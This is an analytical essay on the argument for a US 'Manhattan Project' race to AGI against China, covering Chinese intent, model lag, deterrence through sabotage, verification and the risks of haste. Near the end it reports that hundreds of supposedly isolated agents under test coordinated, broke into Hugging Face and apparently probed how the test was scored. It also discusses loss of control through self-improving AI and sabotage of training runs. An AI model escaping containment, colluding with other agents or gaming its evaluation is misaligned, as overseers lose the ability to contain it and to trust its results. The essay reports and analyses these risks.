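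**Computing power.** Beijing has not taken over the data centers of Alibaba, Tencent and other large companies. Washington hasn't taken over Microsoft's or Google's either, though American companies are trying to build AGI. A government takeover of data centers could reveal a state-run effort like the Manhattan Project, but its absence doesn't rule out a race between private companies.

**Open models.** Chinese officials still promote open models, which Americans can download. They would be unlikely to encourage companies to publish a model that they thought could give China lasting dominance. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi again praised open source and described AI as a public good, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Heads of Chinese laboratories said that they felt no pressure to stop publishing, but there were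 public reports that Beijing was considering limits on exports of its most advanced models. Such limits would be the first of Chan's indicators to change. They would not prove a race to AGI, since a government might restrict a model because it was good at hacking.

### The case that Beijing wants both

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group that closely follows party documents, argues the opposite in its October 2025 article *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. It accepts that Beijing wants AI adoption but denies that this is a reason to doubt its interest in AGI. Spreading AI through the economy earns money and public support, while frontier research gives China control of the technology. A government can do both, and each can help fund the other.

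This is a strong objection to citing adoption targets as proof that China doesn't care about AGI. The article also lists government actions with AGI in the name, a list the US-China Commission did not have in 2024. In May 2023 the city of Beijing published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI," with shared computing power and public money for research on large models. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a center for AGI software in 2024, and in April 2025 Shanghai announced a program covering several kinds of AGI research.

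How much this proves again depends on what officials mean by "AGI." Chan, who also read the Beijing measures, thought the officials used "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably. Some of the other examples fit his reading. One is a competition in Inner Mongolia for applications of general AI. It attracted more than 120 businesses, and the region wants tenants for its data centers, so the competition looks much more like economic development than an attempt to build a machine that can outthink people.

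The Jamestown Foundation article is least convincing about China's top leadership. It links the AI+ policy's targets to AGI, although they are targets for the use of devices and agents. It says Xi's 2018 call for scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI presupposes an ambition to build AGI, though he didn't use the term. It quotes the words "general artificial intelligence" from the 2017 plan but elsewhere says that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use them.

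The Center for a New American Security published the most recent study of the question, *Superpowers and AGI*, in August 2026. The paper examines Chinese policy through four lenses and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of them. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley and might never become one.

That judgment fits the documents. The Chinese state wants to lead in AI, it pays for some research on AGI, and since March 2026 it has had a national plan that mentions AGI. No public document shows a deadline for AGI, a dedicated national budget or an official in charge, any of which would be good evidence of a race. The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Helberg gave Reuters.

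### Companies that say they want AGI

The evidence about companies is much clearer. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." He used the English letters, which avoids the ambiguity of the Chinese term. Chan collected similar statements from the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, three other leading developers. Moonshot's founder said he chose the company's name because reaching AGI would be a moonshot.

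Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, went furthest. In a presentation in the fall of 2025, he said that the industry now regards AGI, which he defined as AI with human-level general cognitive abilities, as a certainty. He expected AI to then advance to superintelligence that can repeatedly improve itself. The same prediction leads Americans to talk about a decisive first-mover advantage.

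Chinese AI executives are open about their AGI ambitions. Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit called AGI-Next in Beijing on January 10, 2026, with speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Chan argues that if Beijing wanted to conceal a national AGI project, it would probably have told its most prominent executives to stop using the term.

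Executives also have reasons to exaggerate. Song-Chun Zhu, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, complained that most people in companies who talk about AGI have done little deep research on it and use it as "a term for fundraising," according to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. Zhu isn't neutral, because he competes with them for attention and talent, but his complaint is plausible. The same doubt applies to American executives' claims about AGI.

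Chinese leaders know what these companies want. Xi met Liang in 2025, and Premier Li Qiang invited MiniMax's founder to a meeting early in 2026, a few weeks after the company listed in Hong Kong. But officials can value DeepSeek for its cheap models, its prestige or its independence from American suppliers without sharing its founder's goal.

### The two Beijing institutes and a different route

The two Beijing institutes that SCSP cited in its memo have similar names and do rather different work.

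The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018 with government support, is best known for large models. In 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters and was then among the largest in the world. The academy has also worked with foreigners on safety. In March 2024 it helped host a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. The United States has since put the academy on the Entity List, a list of organizations that need a license to receive American technology. This has made cooperation harder, according to an article in The Wire China.

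The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is the better example for people who believe in a state effort. Zhu, a computer vision researcher who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, founded it in 2020. The city's government and party committee and two national ministries supported it, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The publicly funded institute's task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human being, which is AGI in the American sense.

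Zhu doesn't expect to reach AGI by training ever larger language models. His best-known creation is Tong Tong, a simulated child who began by recognizing toys and now does household chores in a virtual world. She is clearly not a rival to GPT-6 Astra. The Chinese state supports a search for AGI through the institute, but Tong Tong's abilities suggest that this search is at an early stage.

William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have argued for years that Americans underrate such work. Their *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022) describes about 30 Chinese organizations working on conventional AI, brain-inspired AI, and devices that connect brains to computers. They concluded that China regards all this research as moving toward general AI, by which they meant software that copes with new situations more independently and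 effectively, whether or not it thinks as people do.

CSET's later study *Wuhan's AI Development* applies the argument to a single city. Wuhan has some 2,000 research and high-technology enterprises, a network of computing centers, and AGI projects whose developers expose AI to real-world problems. The study treats this as part of China's progress toward general AI.

This view could explain why Chinese officials talk so much about factories. An American laboratory typically trains a model on text first and gives it tasks afterward. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), described a loop in which developers build a "brain" that understands language and images, and then give it hands and feet. The system predicts what will happen when it acts, sees what happens, and learns from the difference. If intelligence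 has to develop this way, putting AI into robots, hospitals and city governments is a form of AGI research, and the adoption targets could serve that research as well.

Official documents are consistent with this. The State Council wants many paths explored, Beijing's measures mention embodied and brain-inspired systems, and Shanghai's program includes both. American observers who track only the size of Chinese language models and the number of Nvidia chips in China could miss a success on another path.

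Nearly everything China does with AI would then count as work toward AGI, so a city that buys traffic software for ordinary reasons would produce the same evidence as one that hopes to develop a general intelligence. A result could distinguish the two, such as a system that learned by acting in the world and then outperformed language models at a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. No such system has appeared, and the most capable Chinese systems, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, are large language models built much as American ones are. Hannas and colleagues make a good case for watching other approaches, but a weaker case for expecting those approaches to reach AGI first.

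### How far behind the Chinese models are

Researchers usually express the gap between two groups of models as a delay. If an American model first reaches a certain score in January and the first Chinese model to match it comes out in May, the Chinese developers are four months behind on that test.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four months. This is a rough guide to China's position, because Chinese laboratories make most of the best open models. It does not compare countries directly, since some American models are open and a Chinese company could have a better model that it has not released. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, put the lag for two Chinese models at four to seven months, based only on cyber tasks.

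Other comparisons depend heavily on the date. The tie Luong reported between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 dates from January 2026. By late September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led a revised version of the index she used, which Artificial Analysis runs, with 58 points. The Chinese developer Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its new open model and ranked it ahead of the other leading open models.

Participants in a June 2026 Brookings discussion, *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, said the United States was ahead in software and agents, and China was ahead in AI for physical machines.

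Some of the closeness may come from distillation. Laboratories that rely on it can follow a leader cheaply, but they would have trouble overtaking one because they need a stronger model to learn from. Chinese engineers have also found their own ways to make models more efficient, as Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes. For example, Alibaba has halved the memory its models need, without losing performance, by storing their numbers with lower precision. Chan testified that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, though some of them worked in the United States.

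Chinese companies are therefore close enough that Washington can't assume a long lead. But these figures don't measure intent. A company that wants to sell a good programming assistant and one that wants to build AGI would both try to improve their models' reasoning and coding, so either could end up four months behind. The scores aren't evidence of what the government wants either, since DeepSeek's would be the same whether or not Xi cared about AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence clearly aims at AGI but hardly appears in these comparisons.

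Chinese models could be only slightly behind American ones while both are still far from AGI, so the lag doesn't measure how close China is to AGI.

### When Americans misjudged a rival

Kuiken advised assuming that China is further ahead than it appears. When the United States assessed its rivals' nuclear weapons and missiles, that kind of assumption was badly wrong in some cases and would have been right in one.

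The Manhattan Project itself began with an overestimate of Germany's program. Scientists who had fled Europe had good reason to fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and the country had excellent physicists and access to uranium. But in 1942 the German army decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, and the remaining research stayed small. The Americans didn't know this until late 1944, when a scientific intelligence team examined papers captured in Strasbourg. By then the American program was too large and too close to success for its leaders to stop. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left when he learned that Germany had no bomb for the Americans to deter.

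In the late 1950s, American politicians and some military officials warned of a "missile gap" in favor of the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers had launched the first satellite in 1957, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted about mass-producing missiles. US intelligence analysts projected that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in the 1960 presidential election. Satellite photographs then showed that in 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles in place, probably four, while the United States had dozens. The analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders had decided to build as many missiles as their factories could produce.

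US officials underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most probably have one in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. Soviet scientists tested one on August 29, 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had expected them to need as long as twenty years, partly because he thought they lacked good uranium ore. He was wrong about the ore, and spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet scientists details of the American design.

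The Soviet atomic bomb program gives reason to doubt that a chip shortage will hold China back for many years. Then as now, Washington had a rival that lacked a scarce input, and it had reason to fear theft. The resemblance is much weaker on intent. American officials in 1949 had little doubt that Stalin wanted a bomb, but they misjudged how soon he would get it. Estimates of China's delay in reaching AGI are fairly good, but people disagree about whether AGI is its goal.

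In the German and missile cases, Americans inferred that a rival had decided to do something because it was able to, and they could make the same mistake about China. Better information corrected both errors, and CNAS recommends collecting more of it now by tracking the inputs that AGI would need and the points at which AI systems reach important levels of performance. Satellites can photograph data centers as easily as missile bases, but the photographs won't show whether the chips inside are training a candidate for AGI or recommending videos, so analysts would also need to learn about budgets, orders and the people in charge.

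## Whether the argument for racing holds

Better intelligence about China would settle only part of the dispute over racing. An official could be certain that Beijing wants AGI and still think a crash program unwise, or could doubt it and still want the United States to get there first. The case for racing comes in pieces, from the US-China Commission's 2024 recommendation, its members' interviews and SCSP's memo. Put together, it has five premises:

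1. AGI is attainable soon.
2. The first country to have it gains a lasting advantage.
3. China will seek it whatever the United States does.
4. A government program would bring it sooner.
5. Losing the race would be worse than the added danger of haste.

SCSP's memo relied on the first, Kuiken asserted the second and Helberg the third. Asking Congress for a program makes sense only if the fourth is true. There was little argument for the fifth beyond Kuiken's remark that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government.

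Experts disagree by decades on the first premise. RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the five papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) and let the authors define AGI for themselves. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect AGI in the early to mid-2030s, Karl Mueller no earlier than the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps in 15 to 30 years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave even odds of AGI by 2047, and adds that estimates have since become much earlier.

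A government can reasonably prepare for AGI that may arrive soon, but a new crash program has a real chance of deciding the race only if AGI arrives later than Brundage expects and sooner than Kreps expects. If Brundage is right, a program that Congress first funded in 2027 would barely have hired its staff before companies built AGI. If Kreps is right, there is time to try slower and safer policies first.

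### Winning as a safety policy

The better defenders of racing think a rival's AGI is itself a catastrophic risk, so they would reject the common criticism that racing means choosing victory over safety.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. They also think AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government permanent. They oppose an American attempt to monopolize superintelligence, so they had no need to exaggerate what a Chinese monopoly could do.

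An AI system that escaped from a laboratory in Beijing could harm Americans as easily as one that escaped in California. Jack Clark told the House Select Committee that Americans could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China. If American developers are more careful than Chinese ones, an American win lowers the risk of losing control of AI as well as the risk of Chinese domination.

A lead can also give a developer time to be cautious. An American developer that is nine months ahead can spend six months testing its system and still finish first, while one that is level with its rival gives up first place by stopping to test. This argument works only if the leader uses the time for testing, and a leader that believes first place decides everything has a strong reason to spend it on the next model.

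Racing may raise one catastrophic risk while lowering another, so judging these proposals requires estimating which change is larger, not just choosing between safety and winning.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Let *r* be the chance that whoever builds AGI first loses control of it, and give that outcome a cost of 100. Let *w* be the chance that, if control holds, the rival is first. That outcome costs *L*, on the same scale, so an *L* of 100 would mean that losing to the rival is as bad as losing control. An American win under control costs nothing. The expected cost of a policy is then

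100*r* + (1 − *r*) × *w* × *L*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose racing carries a 10% chance of losing control of the AI (*r* = 0.10) and, if control is kept, a 20% chance that the rival wins (*w* = 0.2). Slowing down changes those chances to 4% and 50%. If losing control counts as 100 points of harm and a rival's win counts as *L* points, the expected harm is 10 + 0.18*L* from racing and 4 + 0.48*L* from slowing down. Racing therefore adds 6 points of expected harm from loss of control and removes 0.30*L* points from a rival's win, so it is better only if *L* is above 20.

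That threshold is fairly low. Many Americans would say that a Chinese monopoly on AGI is more than a fifth as bad as losing control of the technology. Given these numbers, they should want to race, and it would be unfair to accuse them of ignoring safety.

But the example assumes that China does not respond. If China speeds up because America does, racing helps America less, and *w* under racing might be 0.35 instead of 0.2. If both countries also skip tests to keep up with each other, *r* rises too, perhaps to 0.15.

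| Assumption | Cost of racing | Cost of slowing | Racing is better if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival does not respond | 10 + 0.18*L* | 4 + 0.48*L* | 20 |
| Rival speeds up | 10 + 0.315*L* | 4 + 0.48*L* | about 36 |
| Rival speeds up and both cut corners | 15 + 0.2975*L* | 4 + 0.48*L* | about 60 |

Whether to race depends on how bad it is to come second, how much racing improves the odds of coming first, and how much danger haste adds. The US-China Commission's recommendation does not estimate any of these. SCSP's memo never mentions loss of control, so it could not have weighed the danger of haste against the other two factors.

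The example also leaves out war, treats the two countries as equally careful, and counts an American win as harmless. The critics of racing object to leaving out war and to treating an American win as harmless.

### How long a lead would last

How bad it is to come second depends on whether the first country to build artificial general intelligence gains a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which examined the commission's recommendation within weeks of its release, identifies two conditions for such an advantage. Military power has to jump suddenly, because rivals can keep pace with gradual improvement. The new system also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy American cities has not lost decisively.

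They wrote about superintelligence because it offers the clearest case of such an advantage. For AGI, they thought a country might gain more from spreading the technology through its economy than from developing it first. The commission's muddled definition leaves it unclear which kind of AI the commissioners wanted. Being first may not be worth much if they meant AI that matches people. It might be worth a great deal if they meant AI that beats the sharpest minds at everything, but that is also the most dangerous kind to build.

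James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that even superintelligence would meet the second condition. In his paper for the RAND and Perry World House volume, he argues that an attacker would need either a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. The first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at once. It would depend on thousands of uncertain steps going right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation.

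A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why this is so hard. If a strike has 1,000 steps that each work 99.9 percent of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that every step will work is only about 37 percent. Not every failure would let a weapon survive, but one surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

Fearon thinks defending against nuclear weapons is even harder. A country facing much better missile defenses can use decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or small bombs smuggled in ahead of time. He gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy. No country can safely invade it because it has nuclear weapons, and economic growth from AGI would not change that.

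This seriously weakens Kuiken's claim of "perpetual strategic disadvantage," though coming second would still do some harm. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China seize territory such as Taiwan. Countries without nuclear weapons have less protection. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves, so his paper gives readers reason to worry less about Chinese domination but not about loss of control.

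Vaynman and Volpe reach a similar conclusion based on the pace of technology. They expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time, and they cite DeepSeek as evidence that export controls have not stopped China from catching up. This expectation is reasonable for the models of 2025 but less safe for a system that can improve itself, because even a short lead might grow.

Mueller, a RAND political scientist, adds that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a Chinese government that wrongly expects America to gain unbeatable weapons could attack to prevent it. He therefore advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its military. The commissioners did the opposite when they put a race for AGI at the top of a public list of recommendations to Congress.

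### A rival with a reason to attack

Hendrycks and colleagues accept more of the case for racing than Fearon does. They think superintelligence may be close and could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power. For that reason, they expect rivals to stop any country that openly pursues it. The same reasoning led Schmidt, who had chaired NSCAI, to reject the US-China Commission's Manhattan Project proposal by name.

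They reason from the rival's position. If the United States builds superintelligence and loses control of it, China is in danger. If the United States keeps control, China is at America's mercy. Chinese leaders lose either way, so they have good reason to wreck the project before it succeeds. An attacker could climb a ladder of increasingly open measures:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read the developers' messages and learn what to target.
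2. **Covert sabotage.** An insider corrupts the training data, or hackers make chips fail more often, and the finished model turns out to be disappointing.
3. **Open cyberattack.** Hackers shut down a data center's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or saboteurs destroy the buildings.
5. **Wider conflict.** The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

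*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction," or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It argues that a government probably couldn't escape the standoff by putting its data centers underground. An underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and a hacker or a disloyal employee could still get in.

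"Superintelligence Strategy" is a little unfair to the commission's project. It describes a compound in the American desert, full of chips and top researchers, built to gain a strategic monopoly. The commissioners mentioned neither a compound nor a monopoly. The description better fits the memo from Schmidt's own organization, SCSP, which proposed a cluster on a military base. The paper also recommends building big data centers far from cities so that an attack would not endanger civilians, whereas SCSP wanted its cluster in the Washington region.

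Katzke and Futerman list three conditions under which a country could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means. The country might keep the project secret, which they think is nearly impossible at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might believe that they can win, in which case the country can't count on winning. A public recommendation to Congress rules out secrecy and, to the extent that it persuades anyone in Beijing, also rules out the possibility that China doesn't understand what superintelligence means.

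If racing in the worked example also brings a 5 percent chance of a war that does 60 points of harm, the expected harm from racing rises by 3 points. In the version where the rival does not otherwise respond, the threshold for *L* rises from 20 to 30. These numbers are invented, like the others, but they illustrate how even a small chance of war can offset much of the gain from racing.

### Doubts about the threat of sabotage

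It is much less certain that the threat of sabotage would stop anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, share the aim of avoiding a race but expect sabotage to slow progress rather than halt it for good. They also point out that better computer security could make the standoff more dangerous. If projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, a country willing to spoil a training run would have only missiles left and would have to decide whether to start a war.

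Secrecy also makes deterrence harder. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat won't deter unless each side's readiness to attack is common knowledge. Yet they recommend covert attacks, partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so a victim may blame a software bug. An attack that nobody recognizes can delay a project, but it gives the victim no reason to expect another.

Mueller argues that the American AI industry is too large, and spread across too many companies and sites, for a few small attacks to cripple it. He also doubts that the United States could easily make its own industry vulnerable enough to reassure China, as a strict version of MAIM would require. Rather than attack, Chinese leaders might prefer to let the Americans do the expensive research, steal or copy the results, and put them to use faster. That would fit Yao Shunyu's confidence that Chinese teams can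 quickly copy a proven path.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that MAIM already described the situation between the leading AI powers. American companies have since kept building larger data centers and better models, so the threat of attack does not appear to have held them back much. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that nobody has yet tried openly enough for a monopoly to provoke an attack, but if so, their theory remains untested.

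None of this makes the case for racing sound, because China might carry out a threat to interfere even if the threat failed to deter the United States. The critics' argument fails only if China is unable or unwilling to interfere, and American planners can't safely assume either. If China would rather steal the American program's results than destroy them, the American lead would be short.

*Superintelligence Strategy* supports continued competition and the eventual development of superintelligence. It recommends making more chips in the United States, keeping chips away from terrorists and hostile small states, and using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. It would eventually allow several countries to develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision. It rejects a voluntary moratorium, arguing that armies want the dangerous abilities and that no government could check that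 the others had stopped.

### Trust and verification

The third premise depends on China racing whatever the United States does. The public record does not prove that Beijing has committed itself to a race. If China's effort depends partly on America's, a US crash program could prompt the Chinese effort it is meant to beat.

*The Manhattan Trap* expresses this in terms of game theory, with two countries that must each decide whether to race or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, each country's best outcome is for both to hold back, and each races only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because even the winner would face the risks of war, of losing control of its system, and of the people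 who run it taking power at home.

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement must punish countries that cheat, because they gain by cheating, whereas in a trust dilemma it mainly has to convince each side that the other is holding back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026) also argue, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

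This works only if governments see the dangers the same way. A leader who thinks loss of control is unlikely and winning would bring total dominance is in a prisoner's dilemma, regardless of how theorists classify the race. Kreps applies that term to openness about AI, because a country that reveals its progress may fall behind one that hides its own.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) describes how quickly trust failed when twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers met in Paris to play a game called Intelligence Rising. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. Each team was racing because it feared what the other would do with AGI. Because the moderator sets the odds, the game is poor evidence of how Beijing would act, but it does show that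 experienced people can talk themselves into the race assumed in the third premise.

Critics of racing disagree with one another most about verification. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and so would be suitable for inspection. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that military and civilian uses look nearly identical, so inspectors would need access to code and data that no government or company wants to reveal.

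The disagreement is partly about what kind of project one imagines. The systems that some people now call AGI, such as GPT-6 Astra, are commercial products, and an inspector would struggle to tell work on the next one from work on something much more dangerous. Vaynman and Volpe have the better argument in that case. A dedicated cluster on a military base, run by a general, would be far easier to identify, so the program that SCSP wanted is the kind that a treaty could most easily ban.

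Brundage suggests counting chips instead of inspecting code. A small number of companies make the most advanced chips, large clusters need visible buildings and a lot of power, and each chip can do only so many calculations a second. If a country declares a million chips and its records account for the work of 950,000, inspectors need to ask only what the other 50,000 could do. He calls this unexplained remainder "dark compute." The method can miss chips that a country rents abroad, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. But it requires much less of governments than opening their models to foreigners.

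Vaynman and Volpe prefer a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree to keep military AI recognizable, for example with digital watermarks or separate hardware. This might reduce suspicion about weapons, but it would do little about a commercial model that its developer can no longer control.

### What a government program adds

The fourth premise has the least support. TIME reported in August 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were together spending the equivalent of a dozen Manhattan Projects a year on data centers. Even if Congress spent Kuiken's highest estimate, $30 billion, in one year, that would add only about 4 percent to what four of the largest American companies planned to spend in 2026.

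A DX rating would make little difference, since it would mostly move chips from one American customer to another. Faster permits and more electricity would probably help more, and the government can work on both without owning an AGI program or announcing a race.

Security is a better reason to involve the government. Brundage cites RAND research that found leading companies were years away from reliably stopping skilled government hackers, while the companies expected extremely capable systems within months or years. But strict security slows research, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that a large share of the top researchers on such a project would have to be Chinese nationals.

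If a government program does not make AGI arrive sooner, racing does not change the rival's chance of being first, so the country takes on the extra risk of a race without any benefit.

### The price of haste

Kreps makes the only case for speed in the RAND and Perry World House volume. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. Such uncertainty helped produce the crises over Berlin and Cuba early in the nuclear age. A shorter wait would leave less time for mistakes. She also hopes AGI would help leaders simulate a crisis and see how an adversary might read their actions.

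Her argument gives the commission little support. It depends on governments being able to watch one another's progress through signs such as published tests and the scale of computing. She also wants them to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon, and the first Manhattan Project is a poor model for that. She doesn't show that a fast race would stay open, and a country that believes it is about to win has good reason to hide how close it is.

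Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, and he has evidence from companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy under which it might relax its safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers were getting days or weeks with a new model, when two years earlier they might have had months. He accepts that better testing methods explain some of the change. But companies were also still releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found, which is hard to explain by more efficient testing.

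Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the last stage of a race could be much worse because of an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A developer might run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. People could not check each step without slowing the process and losing the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that in a full-speed recursion with today's safeguards, "losing control is highly likely and the default."

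That is their judgment rather than a measurement, but it would greatly change the worked example. Even if "highly likely" means only 50 percent and the other original numbers stay the same, racing has an expected loss of 50 + 0.10*L*. Racing is then better than slowing down only if *L* exceeds about 121, meaning that coming second would have to be worse than losing control of AGI.

A defender of racing can reject the 50 percent, but it is harder to do so while keeping a high value for *L*. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if its abilities grow extremely fast, which is also when developers are most likely to lose control. Gradual progress would give developers more time to correct mistakes and rivals more time to catch up. The worked example uses separate numbers for the danger of haste and the loss from coming second, but the two probably rise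 and fall together. This is the strongest objection to the fifth premise because it relies on the racers' own reason for hurrying.

Racing could be justified if progress were fast enough to give a lasting lead but slow enough to control. The commissioners needed to argue that progress would meet both conditions, and they did not.

Rivalry may also change how much risk officials will accept. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that when physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. The hypothetical 4 percent risk for slowing down is more than 13,000 times as high. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders in a race would accept a risk of 10 percent or more if the alternative was falling behind.

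Until 2026 the fifth premise was purely theoretical. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks.

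The incident shows that a leading American developer could fail to contain its own systems, which weakens Clark's assurance that such risks are manageable at home. It does not show how likely a catastrophe is, because nobody permanently lost control. The fifth premise depends on how much of this danger comes from haste. The pause is better evidence on that point than the attack, because a company would be unlikely to stop training to improve its safeguards unless it thought the extra time would help.

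In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Sam Altman agreed, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Both men run companies that profit from new models, so their support carries some weight, although rules that slow everyone can also protect whoever is ahead. But a month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had called for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals," as Rendall and colleagues report.

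They also quote President Trump from the same week in September: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The quote restates the second premise but doesn't address Amodei's concern about the fifth premise.
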